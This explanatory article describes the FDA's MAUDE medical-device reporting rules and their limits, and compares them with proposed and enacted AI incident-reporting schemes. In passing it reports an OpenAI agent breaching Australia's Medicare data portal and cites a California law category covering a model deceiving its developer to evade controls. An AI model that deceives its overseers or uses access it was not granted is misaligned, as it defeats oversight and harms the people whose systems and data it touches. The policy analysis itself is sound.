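# The FDA's MAUDE database and the design of AI incident reporting

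## How the FDA collects reports about medical devices

The Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s public collection of reports about medical devices that malfunctioned or may have harmed someone. The FDA regulates products from infusion pumps and pacemakers to diagnostic software, and MAUDE is one of the main ways it learns what goes wrong after a device goes on sale. Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and nursing homes are legally required to report certain events, and clinicians, patients and anyone else may report voluntarily. People who write about AI policy often cite the FDA's system as a model for reporting AI incidents, though some health-law scholars say it misses too much.

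Congress laid the basis for the reporting system in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The first reporting rule followed in September 1984 and applied to manufacturers and importers, according to the history in the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting*. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 required hospitals and similar institutions to report too, and the FDA's files of their reports begin in 1991. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) dates the core of the present regulation, Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, to December 1995.

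The FDA now receives more than two million medical device reports (MDRs) a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, and its downloadable files held about 23.6 million master records through 2025. Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, so the public account of how a device failed was usually written by the company that made it. RAPS, a regulatory affairs society, gave the 95% figure in its coverage of research led by Alexander Everhart of Washington University.

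### Who must report, and when

Part 803 covers deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. In the University of Pittsburgh's paraphrase of the rule, a serious injury is one that threatens life, leaves permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such damage. A malfunction is a device's failure to meet its specifications, including claims on its label, or otherwise to perform as intended. A device that didn't break can still count as contributing to a death because of poor design, misleading labeling or user error.

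Manufacturers have the central reporting duty, which is set out in the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations). A manufacturer must report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of becoming aware of information, from any source, that "reasonably suggests" a device it markets may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to information that reasonably suggests the device has malfunctioned, if a repeat of the malfunction, in that device or a similar one from the same company, would be "likely" to kill or seriously injure someone or to play a part in such harm.

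A manufacturer must report even if it does not believe that its device did the harm, as long as the information reasonably suggests that it may have. It must also report some malfunctions that hurt nobody. If the alarm on a ventilator fails while a nurse is standing beside the bed and the patient is unharmed, the manufacturer must still report the failure, because the next patient might be alone. It would not have to report a scuffed casing that has no bearing on safety. The rule therefore covers some near misses, which are incidents that could have caused harm but did not. However, the manufacturer makes the first judgment about what is "likely", which gives it some discretion over what to report.

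The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit* requires a manufacturer to file a report within five work days of becoming aware that a reportable event needs remedial action, such as a recall or a repair, to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health". The manufacturer may learn this from any information, including an analysis of trends across many reports. If the FDA requests five-day reports in writing, the manufacturer must also file one for every later event of the same nature involving substantially similar devices, for as long as the request specifies.

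Importers have 30 calendar days to report too. The eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires them to send reports of deaths and serious injuries to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and reports of malfunctions only to the manufacturer.

The FDA classes hospitals, nursing homes, outpatient clinics and surgical centers as device user facilities. These facilities must report deaths and serious injuries within ten work days. According to the legal text reproduced by the publisher FindLaw, they report a death to the FDA and also to the manufacturer, if they know who that is. They report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown. Facilities must also send the FDA an annual report, but they do not have to report malfunctions that hurt no one.

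| Reporter | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that could cause either if it recurred | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | FDA | FDA | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days in the cases above |
| Importer | FDA and manufacturer | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer (FDA if the maker is unknown) | No duty | 10 work days |
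| Clinician, patient, anyone else | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |

Voluntary reports come in through MedWatch, the FDA's general safety-reporting program, by telephone or on Form FDA 3500. A nurse who reports as an individual is a voluntary reporter, even though the nurse's hospital is a mandatory one.

### One report, from event to public record

Suppose that on Monday, March 2, 2026, an infusion pump in a hospital delivers a drug far too fast and the patient dies. Staff suspect the pump the same day. The hospital has ten work days, until Monday, March 16, to report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer. If the hospital takes all ten and the manufacturer first hears of the death on March 16, the manufacturer has until April 15 to file its own report.

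The manufacturer must investigate each event and evaluate its cause, while the hospital has to supply only what it reasonably knows. For the manufacturer, "reasonably known" information includes anything it could get by contacting the hospital or testing the pump. If it can't get required information, it must explain why and describe how it tried. It must report anything it learns later in a supplemental report, which is due within 30 calendar days according to the eCFR. If its engineers conclude in April that every pump of that model needs a software fix to prevent more deaths, the five-day limit starts when they reach that conclusion.

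The hospital's duty to report depends on how badly the patient was harmed. If the patient had survived with permanent damage, the hospital would have had to report only to the manufacturer, and the FDA would have relied on the manufacturer to pass the information on. If a nurse had caught the error before the drug reached the patient, the hospital would not have had to report it at all. The manufacturer would still have had to file a report, but only if someone told it about the fault.

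The report itself is part checkboxes and codes, part free text. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the fields that the public can see. They include:

- the brand, model, lot number and maker of the device, and its unique device identifier
- the date and type of event, with one set of codes for what went wrong with the device and another for what happened to the patient
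- a narrative of the event, and a separate narrative in which the manufacturer gives its evaluation
- the occupation of the person who first reported the problem, and whether that person is a health professional
- whether the manufacturer examined the device, and any remedial action such as a recall

Reporters leave many of these fields empty, and MAUDE does not display empty fields, so a reader may not notice what is missing. Since 2024 the FDA's submission system has rejected initial manufacturer reports that lack problem codes, but the code may not identify a problem, because one of the permitted codes is "Insufficient Device Problem Information".

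Before publishing a report, the FDA removes trade secrets, confidential business information and private medical details, and marks where it removed them. It also removes the identities of the reporter and the hospital. MAUDE's monthly update covers everything received through the end of the previous month, so the manufacturer's report of April 15 would appear in May. The public search page covers the last ten years and returns at most 500 results at a time, so researchers generally work from the downloadable files. In those files, the hospital's report and the manufacturer's report are two separate records. If an importer and the patient's family had also reported, the files would contain four records of the same death.

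Some events don't get their own record because the FDA can exempt companies from parts of the rule. From 1997 to 2019, its Alternative Summary Reporting program let some companies report events in batches, and those events never appeared in MAUDE. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes new research finding that summary reporting continued after the program ended, under exemptions the FDA had not made public.

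Part 803 lets a company that files a report deny that the report is an admission that its device caused the reported event. A published report also does not necessarily reflect a conclusion by the FDA.

### Why the counts give no rate

The FDA warns readers not to use MDRs to estimate how often a device causes harm, to track changes in that rate over time, or to compare one device with another. Its reasons are that people under-report events, that some reports are inaccurate, that nobody has verified whether the device caused the event, and that the reports don't show how often people use the device.

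The number of reports in MAUDE doesn't show how often a device goes wrong per use. Suppose MAUDE holds 40 reports about pump A and 40 about pump B, but hospitals have used pump A 1,000 times and pump B 1,000,000 times. If every event led to exactly one report, pump A went wrong in 4% of uses (one in 25) and pump B in 0.004% (one in 25,000), a thousandfold difference that doesn't appear in the report counts.

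Knowing the number of uses would help, but it would not settle the matter. Write N for the number of uses, p for the chance that any one use leads to a reportable event, and q for the share of those events that somebody reports. Then the expected number of reports is

R = N × p × q

and MAUDE supplies only R. If the hospitals using pump B report one event in ten, those 40 reports stand for 400 events, and the true rate is once in 2,500 uses. Even this is too tidy, since duplicate records and events that the device did not cause both push R upward.

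The same problem affects trends. The FDA's files hold 53,114 device records for 2000 and 2,888,001 for 2025. More dangerous devices, wider use or more conscientious reporting could each produce such a rise, and the counts alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Similarly, Babic and colleagues note that a company with an unusually large number of reports may just be unusually diligent about filing them.

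The reports can draw attention to a hazard. If twenty hospitals describe the same pump failing in the same odd way, engineers have reason to investigate, however many of those pumps are in use. The FDA seems to want people to use the reports this way, as one source among several.

The agency calls MAUDE a "passive surveillance system", meaning that the FDA learns of harm by waiting for reports. Active surveillance means looking for harm in records of use, whether or not anyone has reported it. A registry of everyone who received a particular hip implant, for example, includes both the patients who did well and those who needed a second operation. It therefore provides the total number of patients with the device, which MAUDE lacks. Electronic health records and insurance claims can serve the same purpose, though less neatly. The two approaches overlap somewhat, because the FDA lets some manufacturers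 draw their MDRs from registries, health records or claims. MAUDE marks those reports with a special exemption number.

### The move to AEMS

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a platform meant to replace seven databases for drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. The old systems together handled about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run. Reports on drugs, vaccines and cosmetics moved first. The FDA said AEMS would replace MAUDE in May.

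The deployment for device reports was delayed. The FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements*, a schedule of changes to its electronic reporting system, lists only test deployments for May and June. It gives July 27 as the date for the actual deployment, after an outage of several days, but does not show whether that deployment went as planned. Device reports were still reaching the public in the autumn through openFDA, the agency's data service, which carried an update dated October 20.

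AEMS changes little for the people who have to file reports. *Adverse Events Centralized*, a briefing for companies by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that AEMS does not change the reporting requirements. The electronic format and destination address also stay the same, except that the system no longer supports some country and event codes. The eCFR's *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit* shows that Part 803 was still in force on August 17, three weeks after the scheduled switch.

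The larger change is for readers. Morgan Lewis expects AEMS to offer device reports back to 1986, charts that users can generate themselves, and publication in close to real time, based on how it already works for drugs. *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research center at the University of Minnesota, said it was unclear how anyone would check the credibility of reports published that fast. The FDA cautions that AEMS contains duplicate, incomplete and unverified reports. It also cautions that the reports can't be used to calculate how often events occur, so a user who charts pump A against pump B will still see only that each has 40 reports.

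## The case for combining mandatory and voluntary AI reports

Supporters of hybrid reporting argue that the law should require developers to report AI failures and that the government should invite users to report them too. Developers have the logs, test results and engineers needed to work out what went wrong, but they may stay silent because a report could lead to a lawsuit, regulatory action or bad press. Users see harms that a developer may never notice. Suppose a city's benefits chatbot keeps giving an outdated deadline to people who write in Spanish. Each answer looks normal in the developer's logs, and only caseworkers who meet people who applied too late will spot the pattern. A law could hardly compel every caseworker to report, so their reports would be voluntary.

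Some evidence suggests that extra channels add information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the reporting systems of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one main system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added detail to another 7%.

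Reports from members of the public may be harder to collect. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim also cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A government web form would probably miss most complaints about AI. The FDA's rule partly addresses this, because a complaint that reaches the manufacturer can oblige the manufacturer to file a report.

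### The CSET and Stanford designs

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes three channels for reporting AI incidents. AI companies and other "AI actors" would have to report certain incidents promptly to an outside body, such as a government agency. They could also voluntarily report incidents that the requirement doesn't cover. Everyone else, including journalists and watchdog groups, could submit citizen reports.

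One federal authority would set minimum requirements for all three channels, and individual agencies could then adapt them. Dixon and Frase want this because US states' data on hospital errors proved hard to combine. More than half of the states based mandatory reporting on the same national list of serious events, but many changed the list or its definitions. The CSET design also includes an independent investigation agency and, possibly, automatic recorders that would save technical data when an AI system fails. It does not specify which incidents companies would have to report.

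*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 conference paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes the Stanford design. It would at first require core AI developers to report only narrowly defined, severe events, such as safety-critical failures, emergent malicious behavior and security breaches. Voluntary reports from users and from companies that build on the models would cover less severe harms. Regulators would review the criteria regularly and widen them if the reports showed a need.

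Gailmard and colleagues also want to make reporting less risky for companies. A developer that reported promptly and openly could be protected from punishment, unless it had been willfully negligent. Their plan uses existing agencies where possible, so a report about AI in a medical device would go to the FDA. They concede that people could learn little from the reports about the size of a risk without figures on how often each model is used. MAUDE lacks the same kind of figures, so no one can calculate rates from it.

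The National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the US president, recommended a pilot reporting system in November 2023. According to Dixon and Frase, it would cover the most concrete and severe events, such as deaths, substantial injuries and national security risks, and reports would go to existing regulators. They object that because AI is a general-purpose technology, some incidents could fall outside every regulator's responsibility. This objection also applies in part to the Stanford plan, although collecting reports centrally would help.

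Later calls for a national system have mostly followed the same pattern. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, urged Congress to standardize the tracking of AI incidents in *Pass the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wants a national database with mandatory reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary reports of near misses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). CSET again urged mandatory reporting in late 2025, according to Mitchell's *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*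 (2025).

This agreement is not fully independent, because some of the people who wrote the California report also wrote the advisory committee's recommendation. Gailmard, Spence and Daniel Ho worked on both the California report and the Stanford paper.

### What the proposals take from the FDA

Gailmard and colleagues draw most directly on the FDA's device system, citing its Medical Device Reporting program, which supplies the reports in MAUDE, as a successful hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting. But they don't show what share of device failures the program catches. They also list device malfunctions among the risks found through FAERS, which was the FDA's database for drugs. Their example does show that one agency can run mandatory and voluntary reporting together, as the FDA has for decades.

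The other proposals have a looser connection to MAUDE. Dixon and Frase base their healthcare argument on systems for reporting hospital errors, and their main text doesn't discuss FDA device reports. Bommasani and colleagues mention FDA systems for drugs and vaccines, but their example of a working hybrid is the web portal of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Gailmard and colleagues say that CISA was still moving to a hybrid model in 2025 and that the rule for the mandatory part was unfinished. The Bloomberg Government article refers only to the FDA's tracking of device failures in general, and Wei and Heim describe the advisory committee as following the FDA's voluntary systems.

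Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers file 90% of the reports in what they call the FDA's central database, MedWatch, because the law requires it. The figure for MAUDE is similar, at more than 95%. The estimate suggests that the FDA would receive far fewer reports without this requirement, but it doesn't show how many events manufacturers don't report.

### Whether a legal duty produces more reports

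Dixon and Frase cite evidence from New York, where hospitals had to report adverse events to a state system called NYPORTS. This mandatory system recorded 11,028 events between 1998 and 2003, about 63 times as many as the 176 collected from the state over a similar period by a voluntary national system. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, ran the voluntary system.

However, the two systems counted different things. The Joint Commission asked for "sentinel events", which result in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, while New York also required hospitals to report lesser events. This difference would fully explain the gap if only 1.6% of New York's events had met the Joint Commission's standard. If 10% had met it, the mandatory system would still have collected about six times as many. The state requirement may also have lowered the voluntary count, because a hospital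 that had already reported a death to the state had little reason to report it again to the Joint Commission.

Dixon and Frase also write that a voluntary federal patient safety program has only 103 registered "providers", compared with 6,129 hospitals in the country. These numbers aren't comparable, because their source for the 103 is a list of patient safety organizations, which collect reports from hospitals, and one organization can serve many hospitals.

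A study of one hospital gives a better idea of what a duty to report achieves. In 2001 New York ordered its hospitals to look back over two years for events they had failed to report, and let them submit those events without penalty. *Using administrative data to improve compliance with mandatory state event reporting* (2002) describes how one hospital did this. Staff used diagnosis and procedure codes to pick out 5,500 suspicious records from more than 60,000 hospital stays. They reviewed 560 cases and found 213 that the hospital should have reported, in addition to the 211 events it already had.

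This hospital had originally reported at most about half of its reportable events (211 out of 424), since a review of more records might have found others. *Patient safety in primary care* cites research by Classen and colleagues in which voluntary reporting missed 90% of adverse events. The two studies used different methods and definitions, so the difference is only suggestive, but it fits the view that a duty to report helps a good deal and still leaves many events unreported.

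The vehicle-crash figures have similar problems. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. Dixon and Frase compare 42 crashes that the agency investigated between 2016 and 2021 with 522 that it recorded from company reports after the order. The agency chooses which crashes to investigate, so it may have known about many earlier crashes that the first figure leaves out. The number of vehicles with these systems was also growing.

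The dates are doubtful as well. Dixon and Frase say the 522 crashes run from July 2021 to May 2023, but they cite NHTSA reports dated June 2022. The count must cover less than a year, so the rise is steeper than they suggest. The order very probably brought in crashes that the agency would otherwise have missed, but a fair test would compare the number of reports before and after it, and Dixon and Frase don't have the earlier number.

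More reports are useful only if they lead to less harm, and the evidence on that is thinner. In 2001, New York used its data to write new rules against operating on the wrong patient or body part. Reported cases fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Research on data breaches is more encouraging. A 2023 study by Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to their state's attorney general cut consumers' identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%.

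### How much the duty should cover

Supporters of hybrid reporting disagree about which events companies should have to report. Gailmard and colleagues want a short list because a long one could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports and encourage companies to comply superficially. Bommasani and colleagues agree that the list should start narrow. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements could burden companies without producing much useful information. He would focus on critical incidents, and worries that reports could lead to lawsuits. The FDA's rules partly address this worry by letting a company deny that its report is an admission of fault.

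The main objection to a short list is that much of the harm from AI isn't sudden or physical. A hiring model that marks down older applicants could hurt thousands of people without causing a single severe event. Dixon and Frase criticize the advisory committee's proposal for leaving out this kind of harm. Gailmard and colleagues accept that their own narrow list also leaves it out, at least at the start.

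Requiring reports only for a short list of severe harms also leaves near misses to volunteers. If AI resembles medicine, near misses are most of what there is to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If volunteers report as little as they seem to in hospitals, a regulator might hear about a dangerous fault only after it has hurt someone.

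The list has to be clear, whatever its length. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Kesari found that consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole.

The FDA's malfunction rule offers a middle course because it extends a short list of harms to include failures that would be likely to cause them if they happened again. An AI version would cover an agent that nearly shut down a hospital's computers, for example, but not one that booked the wrong restaurant. Like device manufacturers, AI companies would have discretion over what counts as "likely", and some would use it to avoid reporting failures.

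Bommasani and colleagues also raise the possibility of exempting developers from some mandatory reports if they test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary. This seems to conflict with the main reason for incident reporting, which is that testing misses problems.

### AI reporting duties now in law

Several AI laws already require reporting. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

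Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The EU has postponed the duties for those systems until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

| Law | Who must report | Which events | Time limit | To whom | Can the public see reports? |
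|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Manufacturers, importers, user facilities | Deaths, serious injuries, some malfunctions | 30 calendar days for companies (5 work days in urgent cases), 10 work days for facilities | FDA, manufacturer or both | Yes, with redactions |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | No, only anonymized annual summaries from 2027 |
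| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents, in terms close to California's | 72 hours | State government | No, only annual reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | Authority in the country where it happened | Article 73 creates no public database |

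The AI laws generally set shorter deadlines than the FDA does, but California's covers far fewer events. Its four kinds of incident are:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
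- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last resembles the FDA's malfunction rule, because it doesn't require that anyone be hurt. California must also let members of the public report these incidents, so its system is a narrow hybrid. The state's Department of Technology must review some of the law's definitions every year, much as Gailmard and colleagues recommend for reporting criteria.

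The EU's rules look more like the FDA's in that organizations using a high-risk system will have to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents, as hospitals do with devices. Since August 2025, a separate EU duty under Article 55 has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

A 2026 case shows why both the deadline and the list of events matter. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government was not told until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

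If OpenAI knew about the breach by June 30, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by July 3, a 15-day deadline by July 15, and the FDA's 30-day deadline by July 30. Any of these would have given the Australian government at least an extra month's warning. If OpenAI found out only in late August, a deadline would have made little difference, because the time allowed is counted from when the company becomes aware.

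California's law probably didn't require a report. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and breaking into someone else's database isn't on the state's list unless it leads to one of the listed harms. Even if the law had required a report, it would have gone to an office in California. The Stanford design covers "security breaches", which would probably include a case like this, but the Australian government would still have depended on the American agency to pass the report on.

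## The case that individual reports miss AI failures

Critics of the FDA's device system mainly complain that many events never reach the agency and that the reports it does receive often contain too little to learn from. An AI reporting law modeled on the FDA's rules could have both problems. Some critics also argue that even a carefully completed report about one event can't reveal certain AI failures.

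### Events that go unreported or arrive late

Nobody knows how many device failures go unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys in which about 45% of health professionals said they had encountered an adverse event involving a device, and about 17% said they had ever reported one. These figures are only a rough guide to underreporting, because they come from different sets of surveys, the results varied widely, and the surveys were not specific to the United States.

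According to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, hospitals and other health facilities file only about 0.5% of the reports in MAUDE, and voluntary reporters file about 0.7%. The hospital share is low partly because hospitals send most reports of serious injuries to the manufacturer instead.

The FDA therefore depends on manufacturers, and they often report late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) studied 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. It compared when the manufacturer said it had learned of each event with when the FDA received the report.

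According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 600,497 reports missed the 30-day deadline, or 16% of those with usable dates. Of these late reports, about two-thirds took more than six months and 1,004 concerned deaths. Reports on high-risk devices were late more often (22.4%) than reports on low-risk ones (6.9%). The article's headline figure of more than 1.2 million late reports is less reliable because it includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time.

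Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%) sent more than half of the late reports. A company that files more reports will tend to have more late ones, so these shares don't measure how punctual each company was. Everhart and colleagues could not determine why the reports were late. Companies may have withheld information, or they may have needed time to check it, although the rules allow no extra time for that.

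One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports, or roughly 42,000. According to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025), the manufacturer had been steadily sending on-time reports about the monitor, but the late ones all arrived in the month it recalled the device. The FDA could hardly have used those late reports to spot the problem early.

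The FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting program ended in 2019, but some events can still lack individual records. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible for a program that lets manufacturers group certain malfunctions into summaries. It isn't clear how many of their manufacturers used it.

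Some deaths reported to the FDA are hard to find because the reporter chose another category. Reporters must classify an event as a death if the device may have contributed or if the cause of death is unknown, according to *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse* (2021). They don't always do so. An anonymous report about insulin-dosing software described "one patient death", but its event type was not death, injury or malfunction, so a MAUDE search limited to deaths would have missed it. The report appeared in an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2021, which Babic and colleagues cite as related work.

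### Reports with too little detail

Babic and colleagues looked for reports on 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023 and found 943, little more than one per device. Reports on stand-alone medical software are scarce too. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 between 2015 and 2019, compared with 5.1 million for all devices. Software may be safer or less widely used than pumps and implants, but its failures may also be harder to notice.

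The AI reports had more gaps than reports on devices in general:

| | AI devices | Comparison sample |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a malfunction | 91% | 77% |
| Event location missing | 100% | 90% |
| No information on whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% by the paper's counts (73% in its text) | 43% |
| Event date missing | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation missing | 30% | 13% |

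The paper gives 73% for missing health-professional status, but its own counts are 509 blank entries and 101 marked "No information", or 610 out of 943 (65%). The gap with other devices remains with either figure. The missing locations seem to be mostly a general weakness of MAUDE, since nine in ten reports in the comparison sample lacked them too. But location may matter more for AI, because a model that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different patients.

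Babic and colleagues' own table contradicts their claim that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the AI reports. The two largest product codes (the FDA's labels for types of device) account for 63% of these reports, and the four largest account for 82%. Each code covers at least one device, so no four devices can account for more than 82%. The paper's figure for other devices is about 85%, so AI reports may be no more concentrated than reports on other devices.

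It's also unclear how much of this sample is about AI. Dario, a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, has one of the two largest codes and accounts for 275 of the 943 reports. Many of these involved user error, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. The 2015–2021 analysis excluded blood glucose meters because their approval documents showed no evidence of machine learning.

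The codes can also mislead. In January 2019 a hospital patient's HeartFlow Analysis, a software-based test for blocked heart arteries, came back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterization. HeartFlow investigated and found that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. MAUDE lists the event as an injury.

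Babic and colleagues consider this classification inaccurate because the device didn't cause the injury. Their criticism of HeartFlow seems too harsh, since the FDA's rule covers injuries to which a device may have contributed, including through user error. But "injury" describes what happened to the patient, and doesn't show whether the software, the analyst or both went wrong. Someone counting AI injuries from the codes would include this case, and would learn of the analyst's involvement only by reading the narrative.

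The two reports in the sample that were classified as deaths have the same problem. Both came from relatives of Dario users, and neither contained any sign that the meter was involved. The company may have chosen that classification to be safe.

Reading the narratives helps, but they often don't show whether AI contributed to an event. Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI devices and found that 34.5% had too little information to tell. The 2015–2021 analysis attributed 82% of its 266 events to problems with the data going into the device. Most of these problems were mechanical, such as scanners that moved unexpectedly or stopped mid-scan, and one mammography device accounted for 184 reports. Only 25 events were mainly due to an algorithm's error.

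Mistakes in how people used the devices made up 7% of those events, but 56% of these mistakes harmed a patient, compared with 13% of device problems. In five cases, someone having a heart attack got a normal reading from a home heart monitor that wasn't designed to detect heart attacks. One user delayed seeking care as a result. People have little reason to report a mistake that hurt nobody, which may explain part of the difference in harm rates.

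### Failures that no single case can prove

A complete report can still miss a failure that is visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The tool greatly overestimates the risk, but no single case can show this, because even a perfectly calibrated tool would give an 80% score to 20 healthy people for every 80 who were ill.

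The error is obvious across the whole group. If the scores were right and the patients' illnesses were independent, the number of ill patients would average 80, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. The actual number, 30, is 12.5 standard deviations below that average.

Collecting more incident reports wouldn't show whether the tool is faulty. Its 70 false alarms might produce 70 reports, but so might a well-calibrated tool that gave the same 80% score to 350 patients, since 20% of 350 is also 70. Telling the two tools apart requires information about the patients for whom the tool was right, and nobody files reports about them. A small sample that includes those patients can be enough. If the 80% score were correct, the chance of finding three or fewer ill patients among ten who received it would be less than one in 1,000.

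AI tools can also get worse after release without anyone changing them. Babic and colleagues discuss two ways this can happen:

- **Concept drift** is a change in the relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes. Suppose that 10% of patients with a certain set of symptoms used to need intensive care, but a new virus raises this to 30%. A triage tool that still predicts 10% will now underestimate the danger for 20 more patients in every 100. Each of them could have been one of the original ten.
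- **Covariate shift** is a change in the mix of patients, while the relationship stays the same. Suppose a tool is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. In a clinic where 90% of patients are younger, it is wrong 6.5% of the time. In a clinic where 90% are older, it is wrong 18.5% of the time. Each mistake looks like the ones the tool has always made.

If x stands for a patient's characteristics and y for the outcome, concept drift changes P(y | x), while covariate shift changes only P(x).

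Babic and colleagues also describe a failure that can be seen only by comparing at least two patients. If a skin cancer tool reacts to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, it may wrongly flag harmless moles on paler patients. Two patients with medically similar moles could then get different results, but neither would know about the other.

Researchers have found failures of this kind by checking a tool against hospital records. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured how often it ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't. A score of 0.5 would be no better than chance. The model scored 0.63, well below the 0.73 to 0.83 its manufacturer had claimed.

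According to Babic and colleagues, the FDA's system has no means of reporting drift. That claim may be slightly too strong. Under Part 803, a device's failure to meet its label's claims counts as a malfunction, so a company that discovered a dangerous drop in accuracy might have to report it. But Part 803 doesn't require the company to look for such a drop.

### Recalls and the TruDi case

Recalls offer a partial test of how much MAUDE misses. Ren and colleagues studied 903 AI devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled by August 2024. They found no MAUDE report for 29 of those 43. Seven of the 29 appeared in safety notices on European regulators' websites, which left 22 with no warning in either source.

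The reports were still informative. Manufacturers had recalled 14 of the 52 devices with a MAUDE report (27%), compared with 29 of the 851 without one (3.4%). But the reports may not have preceded the recalls, because Ren and colleagues recorded only whether a device had a report by the end of the study. Their search by device and company name may also have missed some reports.

A vague report did not necessarily mean the device was safe. Manufacturers had recalled half of the 18 devices with a report or notice coded "insufficient information". After adjusting for other factors, the study estimated that devices with this code had about three times the hazard of recall, although plausible values ranged from slightly below one to almost 13 times.

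A recent case shows how hard it is to interpret a cluster of reports. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. TruDi had been on the market for about three years before that, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. These figures come from a Reuters investigation, which Tuoi Tre News republished under the title *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

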